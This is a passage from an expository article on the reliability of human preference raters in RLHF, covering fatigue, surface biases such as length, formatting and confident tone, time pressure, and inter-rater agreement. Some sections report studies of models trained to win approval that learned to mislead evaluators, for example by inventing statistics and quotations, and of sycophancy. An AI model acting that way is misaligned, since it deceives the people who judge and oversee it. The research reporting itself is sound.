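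The students also got faster, with the median time between labels falling from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The largest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady, which suggests the students were improving with practice. The largest fall in agreement, from 82 to 64, came between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had leveled off, so a manager tracking only speed would have suspected a problem too early.

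Abdulmumin and colleagues saw signs of "autopilot" in two of the students, who increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Across all three students, the average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But longer runs don't necessarily show inattention. If the tweets came in random order, the final mix of labels would by itself produce runs averaging about 1.6, and a batch with more neutral tweets would produce longer ones even if the students stayed attentive.

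Scheduling is another possible explanation for the fall in agreement. Agreement was 98 when all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread them over many more days. It isn't obvious why a time gap should matter to people who cannot see each other's labels, but it may reflect other differences, such as one student rushing before an exam while another worked calmly a week earlier. Students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking, which would have inflated the early agreement.

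A smaller check found little drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's jumped between two batches labeled on different days but showed no trend within either batch, which suggests a new standard or a different mood more than gradual fatigue. Flat rates don't rule out fatigue, though, because mistakes in both directions can cancel out. When 80 items came up a second time, one annotator changed the label on 19 of them and the other on 13.

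### What the rater saw before

A rater's standard can shift during a session even when attention holds. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports an experiment with examiners in a clinical skills exam, where medical students perform tasks such as taking a patient's history. Some examiners scored a set of video performances early in the sequence, and others scored the same videos late. The late scores were 1.3 points (6.2 percent) lower, a small effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Because the performances were identical, the students cannot have caused the drop. The ordinary exam scores, which had no such control, showed no significant trend.

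If fatigue makes a rater harsher toward everything, it probably won't affect preference labels. Suppose answer A deserves a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and by evening the rater takes half a point off both. The margin is still 1, so in the Bradley-Terry model the chance of choosing A is still 73 percent. Comparing two answers at the same moment therefore protects against a shift in severity, but not against a rater who stops noticing errors. Projects that ask for separate scores don't have this protection.

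Neighboring items can also influence a judgment. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports assimilation, in which an essay's score is drawn toward the previous essay's score. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described the opposite, becoming more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores. The same paper cites research on order effects in several other labeling tasks, including a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues on hate speech and offensive language. The clinical exam researchers looked for contrast with preceding performances and found none, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task.

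Order effects are easy to mistake for fatigue. If a project leaves its hardest comparisons until the end of the day, even a fresh rater will do worse on them. Giving each rater the items in a different random order solves most of this problem, because every item then appears early for some raters and late for others.

### Preference raters over a session

No published study appears to measure whether contracted preference raters become less accurate over a session. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of none for any kind of human feedback in reinforcement learning. Two later papers study closely related questions.

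*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) followed seven students through 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. For each pair, they read about 1,000 words and made six choices. They had seven days and received $100 each. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, or roughly five hours for all 60, which is a light load next to a full-time rating job. Each student's pace stayed stable from the first pair to the last. Four of the seven reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported fatigue, one said it would have changed their choices and two said it might have.

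A steady pace is only indirect evidence of steady judgment. For example, the fastest student spent a median of 108 seconds per pair, which would require reading more than 550 words a minute even with no time spent on the six choices. The researchers kept this student's data because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and excluding the data changed the results by at most 1.9 percentage points.

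The explanation may well be right, but the second check cannot confirm it. The models trained to reason won 55.2 percent of the votes. If one of the seven raters had tossed a coin for every pair, removing that rater would change the figure by only about 0.9 points. No one could check the student's choices against correct answers either, because the stories had no known winner and agreement among the seven raters was barely above chance.

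Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, gives hourly rates of decline in quality. Fifteen professional annotators compared answers in one of three formats, with five people in each group. The reported "quality degradation rate" was 0.08 an hour for a simple choice between two answers, 0.06 for a five-point scale, and 0.03 for Du's own format, in which annotators use sliders to record support and opposition separately.

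These numbers are weak evidence. Du never defines the measure or says how uncertain the rates are, and with five people per group, one unusual annotator could account for much of a difference between groups. Accuracy also cannot fall steadily at the largest rate, eight points an hour, over a whole working day. A rater who began at 90 percent would be at 26 percent after eight hours, far worse than guessing.

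A company that already employs raters could run a convincing study fairly easily. It could take pairs in which one answer contains a known error, place them at random points in the shift, and record breaks and hours worked. Offering some raters a bonus for accuracy in the last hour would help separate fatigue from low effort. If the bonus restored their accuracy, they had been holding back effort, but if it made no difference, fatigue would be the more likely cause.

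### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask what happens if a rater's state changes which answers they like, rather than just adding mistakes. They define state as the rater's current internal condition, including emotion, attention and self-control. They propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no new data from raters.

The usual Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score depend on the state s:

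P(A over B, in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A | s) − r(B | s)))

Here r(A | s) is how good answer A seems to a rater in state s. If it is the same in every state, the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Otherwise, the dataset mixes judgments made in different states. The reward model isn't given the rater's state for each label, so it fits the average.

The effect on that average is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a rater in the normal state prefers A, f the fraction of labels made in the altered state, and δ the change in preference that this state causes. The average preference becomes

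p + f · δ

In one of the paper's illustrations, raters produce 20 percent of labels in the altered state, which raises the preference for A by 15 percentage points. The average across all labels therefore rises by three points, for instance from 50 to 53 percent, and would stay at 53 even with ten times as many labels.

The shift persists even if raters work alone and don't all have a bad day together, as long as the altered state tends to push their choices the same way. Shared conditions put more people into that state. A vendor that gives hundreds of raters the same quotas and upsetting material can raise f for all of them.

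Shared conditions can also make the labels less informative than their number suggests. If raters work in groups of n and ρ measures how similar the labels are within a group, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1) · ρ

With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. Nobody has measured ρ among preference raters, so the 48 is a worked example and can't be applied to an actual workforce.

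Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, and delay practical advice. They reason that people use their own feelings as information when they evaluate something, and that distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

Only one of the five predictions is directly about raters. It is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to upsetting content, and testing it requires company records. The other four are about the trained models. For example, the emotional style should be strong when users write about trauma or loneliness and weak when they ask neutral questions, and models trained under different rating conditions should differ most on upsetting topics.

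Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company could also produce these patterns on purpose by designing a warm chatbot. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. The pilot could not trace that style to tired or distressed people. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

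Researchers could test the hypothesis with rater records. It would lose support if preferences stayed stable within sessions and over time, after researchers accounted for changes in topic, instructions and the model being rated.

### From distress to tedium

The formula applies to boredom as well as distress, because attention is part of a rater's state. But the direction predicted for distress does not apply to boredom, because there is no obvious reason why a rater who has compared 90 spreadsheet tutorials should start to favor emotional validation.

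Tedium could plausibly change r(A | s) in two ways. A bored rater might notice less of the difference between answers, which would shrink the margin toward zero and make choices nearly random. Or the rater might judge by a shortcut such as length or tone instead of content, which can reverse the margin.

Suppose alert raters judging the credit card question see the correct answer, B, as better by a margin of 1. In the first case, tedium shrinks that margin to 0.3. In the second, bored raters judge by the table in answer A and see A as better by 1. The table below gives the share of labels that favor B.

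| Share of labels from bored raters | Bored raters see less difference | Bored raters go by the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 30% | 68% | 59% |
| 60% | 64% | 45% |
| 100% | 57% | 27% |

If boredom only makes raters less perceptive, B stays ahead no matter how many raters are bored, although the labels understate its lead. If boredom instead makes raters rely on the table, the wrong answer wins once bored raters supply more than half the labels. The margins are invented, and no study has measured which pattern is more common among preference raters.

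Tedium may well affect more labels than distress does. Only some prompts are upsetting, while repetition is part of nearly every rating job.

A modified exposure prediction would suit tedium better than the original. Researchers could show the same pairs of answers to some raters early in their shift and to others late, and compare how often each group picks the longer answer. If the late group picks it more often, that would indicate that time spent rating changes what raters reward, even if they still agree with one another just as often.

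## Which surface features replace careful reading

A rater who stops reading closely still has to pick an answer. Unless they guess, the easiest way is to judge by a surface feature, which is a property they can see without checking the content. In the credit card example, Marek used the headings and the table. Raters can also use length, a confident tone, polished prose, agreement with the user, or an answer's position on the screen.

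Most of these surface features carry some information about quality, so raters are tempted to rely on them. This also makes their use hard to study, because a careful rater may choose the longer answer too, on the grounds that it covers more.

### Length

A rater can see which of two answers is longer without reading either. Longer answers tend to be better when the user needs thorough coverage, as with a packing list or an explanation of a drug's side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test of two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer, so treating every preference for length as a mistake can create new errors.

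The same paper measures this preference with a simple rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule matches 57.1 percent of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, and 57.7 percent in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many models. Both figures are only slightly above the about 50 percent expected by chance.

Longer answers may also come from better models. To estimate how much length and formatting attract votes apart from the strength of the models, LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, added these features to the Bradley-Terry model it uses for ranking. In a later version, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, length has a standardized coefficient of 0.238, against 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. An advantage in length of one standard deviation would therefore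 turn an even contest into about 56 to 44, while the same advantage in headers would barely change it.

Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they are only a rough guide to how contracted raters behave. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that paid crowd workers also gave longer answers higher quality scores, until repetition became a problem. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval, an automated test that uses an AI judge, originally did not correct for length because people showed biases similar to the judge's in the data analyzed.

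### Lists and other formatting

Headings, bullet points and bold text stand out even to someone who is scrolling. They help when an answer consists of steps or compares several options, but hurt when they break an argument into fragments.

Raters sometimes reward formatting because their guidelines require it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for raters whom Scale AI supplied to Nvidia. Raters had to put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If the user hadn't asked for a particular format, raters were to prefer the better-formatted answer. If two answers tied in every other respect, they were to prefer the shorter one.

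In one of the guidelines' examples, a longer answer about photosynthesis, with numbered stages and bullet points, is preferred partly for its style and formatting. A rater who picks the neater of two correct answers is therefore doing the job properly. Raters take a shortcut when they choose by layout before checking whether the answers are correct.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate the effect of such features. For each of five features, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add more of it, then rewrite them again to take it out. Because both versions were rewrites, ideally only the feature differed. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted.

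The reward models in the study chose the list version 89.5 percent of the time, and people liked lists about as much. Across all five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), however, the average correlation with people's choices was slightly negative, at −0.12, so adding more of a feature did not generally make people prefer a response.

For four of the features, participants earned about $15 an hour, judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice. They could not have been tired from a long shift on this task, so their preference for lists is evidence that fresh raters who must explain their choices also favor formatting.

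Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer won 65.5 percent of the time. They treat these as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets, some of which were built partly with language models, so the figure does not measure only what human raters prefer.

### Confident tone

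A rater can pick up a response's tone from the first sentence, while checking a single fact may take several minutes. A confident tone is informative when writers hedge only where they are unsure. But a language model can state a false claim as firmly as a true one, so a rater who trusts its tone can easily misjudge its accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues ran the main experiment on this. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them a median of more than £13 an hour. The answers they rated were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides.

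In the first part, one group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and another group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less. This pattern fits low-effort judging, because refusals are obvious while factual errors take effort to find. It could also mean that workers cared more about getting an answer than about its accuracy.

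For the second part, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in different tones. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Workers then marked errors in 1,500 answers, including versions in simple and complex language. Because an instruction about tone can change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked 300 of these answers for each kind of error themselves.

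The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the workers found the fewest. The rate of errors workers reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The same pattern held for errors in repeating information from the request, which workers could have found by comparing the answer with the request in front of them.

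The exact percentages may be unreliable. The 300 examples were split across five versions, leaving only about 60 answers per tone, so a few answers could noticeably change the researchers' rates. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made them easier to check. But these problems would have to be large to explain why the two groups' rates moved in opposite directions.

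The reason the workers missed so much is less clear. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence for each pair they checked for errors, however long it took. They may have believed the confident answers and seen no need to check, or they may have checked very little and judged the answers by their tone.

Attention checks don't show whether workers read carefully. In some pairs, one answer belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated it lower more than 97 percent of the time. But a worker can see at a glance that an answer about gin doesn't belong under a question about bicycles.

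Workers also marked these misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depended on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression spread to the other judgments. If so, giving workers separate boxes for accuracy, relevance and clarity does not guarantee that they judge each one independently.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive answers were better or people regard good answers as more assertive. Their models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

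### Fluency and learned language

Readers notice fluency without trying, because clumsy prose slows them down. It is a reasonable clue to the quality of a person's answer, since someone who understands a subject can usually explain it clearly. But it no longer separates good answers from bad ones when language models write them. Hosking and colleagues found fluency errors in only about 1 percent of answers even in 2023.

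The remaining surface feature is writing that looks learned. In the researchers' data, complex language had a correlation of 0.53 with perceived quality. They found factual errors in 18.6 percent of the complex answers and 25 percent of the simple ones, so complex language was to some extent a sign of accuracy here. Crowd workers reported almost the same error rate for both, about 4 and 5 percent.

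References create a similar impression, and they are easy to count. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who judged answers over three rounds tended to treat dense text and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also collapsed the many separate criteria they had to apply into a few general impressions. The raters at Anthropic who preferred answers with web addresses that did not work may also have treated references as a sign of quality.

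Jargon appeals to raters less reliably. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4 percent of the time. In their controlled pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people liked it less than one would expect from this figure. The researchers attribute this to a feature being more noticeable when it is isolated. In ordinary data, jargon may also appear in answers that raters prefer for other reasons.

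### Agreement with the user

Raters can usually tell from an answer's opening whether it agrees with the user, but checking whether the user is right can take research. Agreement tracks quality when the user is right, which is often, but it is a bad guide when the prompt contains a mistake. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, raters were supposed to prefer the answer that pushes back in such cases.

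In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) examined whether human feedback rewards sycophancy, or matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution*, they found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference.

Flattery on its own seems to have little effect on people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote prompts that expressed an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and paired a neutral answer with one that agreed excessively. People chose the agreeable answer only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

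One possible reason for the difference is that the participants were reading a stranger's view of modern art, and had no reason to enjoy hearing that the stranger was right. Raters in Anthropic's project wrote their own prompts, so an agreeable answer supported their own views.

Lambert mentions a related question from John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Having a second person judge might reduce sycophancy, but it is awkward in a live conversation, where the next message depends on the answer just chosen.

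A pleasant tone may help an answer even when it doesn't agree with the rater. In LMArena's regression, very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029 and negative ones −0.043. Both are small compared with the coefficient for length.

### Position on the screen

Raters can choose by position without reading the answers. Their choices then correlate with quality only if better answers tend to appear on one side, which random ordering prevents.

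In the HelpSteer2 data, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. The rest had no overall winner. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer raters saw last may have made a stronger impression. Raters also gave the second answer a higher helpfulness score more often, but they assigned those scores while looking at the same pair, so the scores do not help decide between the two explanations.

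The preference for the second answer is a little surprising, since satisficing should favor the first. Some raters may still have satisficed, but not often enough to outweigh whatever helped the second answer.

A better test for position bias is to swap the answers and ask again. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, repeated 10 percent of its comparisons with the order reversed. On average, people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90 percent of the time. Raters who always chose the left answer would have reversed every verdict, so very few can have judged that way. Of the shortcuts here, position has the least support in human data.

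The order of material within an answer may matter more. Lambert describes a known "prefix bias," in which the beginning of an answer disproportionately influences the rater's choice. Raters who read only the opening paragraphs would produce this bias, but so would careful raters who form an early impression and fail to revise it.

Properties outside the text, such as speed, can also affect which response people choose. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a public ranking that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

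### Judging against the clock

The raters in the studies described so far could in principle have taken longer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people have a fixed amount of time to judge answers from a model trained to win approval. On two tasks, they compared judgments of the same models' outputs before and after RLHF.

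In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At 240 words a minute, they could have read only a fifth of it.

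In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the code. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This stood in for human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

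The table shows how judgments changed from before to after RLHF. "Approval" is how often people considered an output correct. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Change in approval | Mistaken judgments | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
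| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became more convincing, but their correctness hardly improved. In the first reading condition, people were wrong more than half the time.

Features other than length and layout also misled people. The trained reading-comprehension model invented statistics and quotations, and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests.

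Low effort is a poor explanation for the increase in mistakes. In the reading task, a correct judgment paid $3 and a mistaken one $1.50. People used the full three minutes whether they were judging the model from before or after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The researchers had also removed evaluators who did badly in a practice round, including some who blindly agreed with the model or submitted what looked like ChatGPT's work.

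In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

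Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model that could fit the full story and reasoned before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they put the cuts back, accuracy was much lower. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found about 30 percent of the programming problems exceeded the code's length limit, a less severe version of the same fault.

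Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software. They said they withheld the story from the reward model because real people with little time cannot check a long article either. That fairly describes some rating jobs, but the original paper disclosed neither choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does not change what the evaluators did. They were experienced, had a reason to be accurate and had three minutes per question, yet they accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers and over 40 percent of the wrong answers the models gave before training. Both tasks used small models that are now well out of date, and no one appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a current model.

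### Whether low effort causes the bias

The claim that low effort causes surface bias in preference labels is an inference. No published experiment on preference rating appears to have changed raters' time, incentives or mental load and then measured how strongly surface features affected their choices. Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit within each task, so their results cannot show whether more time would have helped. Hosking and colleagues did not vary time or pay either.

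Ordinary vote data, such as the Chatbot Arena figure for length, cannot show whether voters use length as a substitute for careful reading. If 14 percent of votes went automatically to the longer answer and the rest were unrelated to length, the longer answer would win 57 percent of the time. It would win just as often if every voter read every word and longer answers were better in 57 percent of pairs.

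An experiment could distinguish these cases by using pairs in which the longer answer is sometimes worse. A simple model of the choice is

log-odds of choosing A = a · (quality of A − quality of B) + b · (length of A − length of B)

Here *a* measures how strongly the rater responds to content, and *b* measures how strongly the rater favors longer answers when quality is equal. Careful raters who like long answers also have a positive *b*. If low effort makes raters judge by length instead of reading, *b* should rise when researchers shorten the time limit or remove a bonus for accuracy.

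Low effort could do damage even if b, the rater's weight on length, stayed the same. Suppose response B is better by one unit and response A is longer by one unit. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, a rater chooses B 82 percent of the time. If haste reduces a, the weight on quality, to 0.4, the figure falls to about 48 percent, because the rater notices so little of the content that a mild preference for length slightly outweighs the difference in quality.

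Psychologists have found that surface features can also replace careful reading in persuasion. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all strong or all weak. When the proposal did not affect the students personally, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it did affect them, nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three.

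This is good evidence that people with little at stake can judge by quantity instead of quality, and a rater seldom has much at stake in a stranger's question. But the students were forming their own opinions. They were not asked to compare two texts or check facts.

Experiments on advice from AI systems come closer to this setting, but they measure reliance on advice rather than on surface features. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images with help from an AI system. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reliance on its advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 estimates in each condition. Accepting advice saves effort, much as trusting a confident tone does, but the difference is small, and relying on advice is sensible when the advice is good.

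*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) has a design that would suit preference rating well. Each participant judged whether short reviews were genuine or fake under ordinary conditions, payment pressure and time pressure. In the time-pressure condition, a correct answer within 30 seconds earned a 50-cent bonus. The AI advice was right for half the reviews and wrong for the other half, so the researchers could separate useful reliance from blind reliance. Replacing the advice with a difference in length or tone would directly test whether raters under pressure rely on such features instead of reading carefully.

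Varying the length of answers can't show on its own why length affects people's judgment. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined how the length of a model's answer affects how well people spot its errors. Longer answers contained more information and took more time and effort to read, so the study could not separate the effects of information, reading time and fatigue.

Haste can also produce random error. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw texts by writers from two experimental groups and picked the one that seemed to come from a human. The fastest quarter of judgments, all under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the groups, while slower judgments favored one group. Haste may not have caused the even split, since judges may have answered quickly when they could see no difference. The fast judges could also have used a shortcut, such as picking the longer text, which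 would produce an even split if each group wrote the longer text equally often.

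## How reliable the labels are

A single label doesn't show whether the rater read both answers or only compared their lengths, so a developer can pay a second person to judge the same pair and check whether the labels match. How often labels match, called inter-rater agreement, is a common measure of label quality, but it is easy to misread. Raters who just pick the longer answer can agree without reading either one, and careful raters disagree when the answers are close in quality.

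### Measures of reliability

Raw agreement is the percentage of items that two raters label the same way. If each item has two possible answers, two raters who choose at random will agree half the time on average, so 72 percent agreement is only 22 percentage points above chance.

Chance-corrected agreement takes out the matches that guessing would produce. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa:

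κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If raters agree on 72 percent of items and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.44. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between opposite preferences as worse than one between a preference and a tie. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works when some items have more raters than others.

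Test-retest consistency compares the labels a rater gives the same item on different occasions. In the credit card example, Tom might choose answer A every time because he values its table, while a colleague chooses B every time. Repeating the item would show that both have stable preferences. A rater who switches may have made a mistake or may have no firm preference. Repeating items helps detect guessing, but it doesn't detect shortcuts such as always picking the longer answer, because a rater who does that is perfectly consistent.

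### How carelessness changes agreement

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that careful raters pick it 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two careful raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Now suppose 30 percent of raters click at random. Two raters drawn from this workforce are both careful 49 percent of the time. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time:

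0.49 × 0.68 + 0.51 × 0.50 ≈ 0.59

If the careless 30 percent always choose the longer answer instead, and length is unrelated to quality, a careful rater still agrees with a careless one half the time. But two careless raters now always agree:

0.49 × 0.68 + 0.42 × 0.50 + 0.09 × 1 ≈ 0.63

| Workforce | Raw agreement | Kappa | Labels favoring the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 68% | 0.36 | 80% |
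| 30% click at random | 59% | 0.18 | 71% |
| 30% choose the longer answer | 63% | 0.27 | 71% |
| All choose the longer answer | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

Clicking at random and always choosing the longer response reduce label accuracy equally here, but choosing the longer response lowers agreement only about half as much. If every rater chooses the longer response, they agree perfectly, and the labels contain no information about quality. Kappa doesn't help because it corrects for chance agreement, not for shared habits.

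Agreement also depends on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. If careful raters were always right on 60 percent of pairs and could only guess on the rest, they would still be right 80 percent of the time overall. But two of them would agree on 80 percent of pairs, instead of the 68 percent expected if every pair were equally hard, though they are no more careful. So one can't determine the share of careless raters from the agreement rate alone.

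### OpenAI's and Anthropic's early figures

In OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon et al.), raters agreed with each other on 72 percent of the training comparisons. On a subset that OpenAI's researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The last two rates have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so they are not clearly different. The comparisons with researchers leave out cases where someone had no preference.

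The hired raters matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another. This is some evidence that careless contractors did not cause most of the disagreement. However, OpenAI had kept only applicants who met a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, so high agreement was partly a condition of getting the job.

Raters' agreement with researchers depended heavily on how difficult the comparison was. It ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient raters on the easiest. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion may have exposed errors that one of them had missed, or the more confident person may have persuaded the other.

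Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether pooling labels helps. On pairs that enough raters had judged, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Independent mistakes would produce a similar gain. If they caused all the disagreement, two equally accurate people who agree 72 percent of the time would each be right about 83 percent of the time, and the majority of three such raters would agree with an equally accurate researcher about 78 percent of the time. Voting would not have helped if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone was guessing. The gain therefore suggests that a good part of the disagreement was noise that pooling can reduce, but it doesn't indicate whether raters and researchers shared a bias.

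The team also checked whether raters' standards drifted. Most batches included comparisons between the same early model's summaries and human-written ones, and how often raters preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant. This check would reveal a large change in standards between batches, but not a dip in attention at the end of each day.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 percent agreement among the raters who produced the training data. A separate group, hired through the same vendors without a screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3 percent. The screening selected for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text, and neither quality necessarily makes people agree.

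Reward models trained on the choices of some InstructGPT raters predicted those raters' choices with 72.4 percent accuracy and other raters' choices with 69.6 percent accuracy. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both groups. This could have been good judgment about quality, a shared preference for long answers, or both.

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63 percent of the time on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and called this poor next to OpenAI's results. But Anthropic had let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, whereas OpenAI had trained its summary raters to match its researchers, so one would expect lower agreement at Anthropic even if the workers were equally attentive.

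All three projects are now old. Bai and colleagues expected the best answer to become harder to identify as answers improve, so raters could agree less often on answers from current models even if they are just as careful.

### Agreement in newer datasets

Later projects differ in what they ask raters and in whom they compare. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which presents a method for training on separate safety and helpfulness scores, had crowdworkers judge each quality alone and, for comparison, both together.

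For *TaP* (2025), people compared answers to 300 sampled prompts. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per pair. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 online workers to score 900 answers and compared each worker's scores with the average of the others' scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement from the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a public dataset with four raters per pair.

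| Source | Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, both at once | 61.7% |
| *TaP* | Human raters with each other | Almost 80% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students, "no preference" allowed | 59%, weighted κ = 0.40 |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Each worker with the others' average | α = 0.32 |
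| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 raters with each other | Weighted κ = 0.39 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref raters with each other | Weighted κ = 0.27 |

The *Safe RLHF* results suggest that some disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. When one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, a rater who can give only one verdict has to decide which quality matters more, and attentive raters will decide differently.

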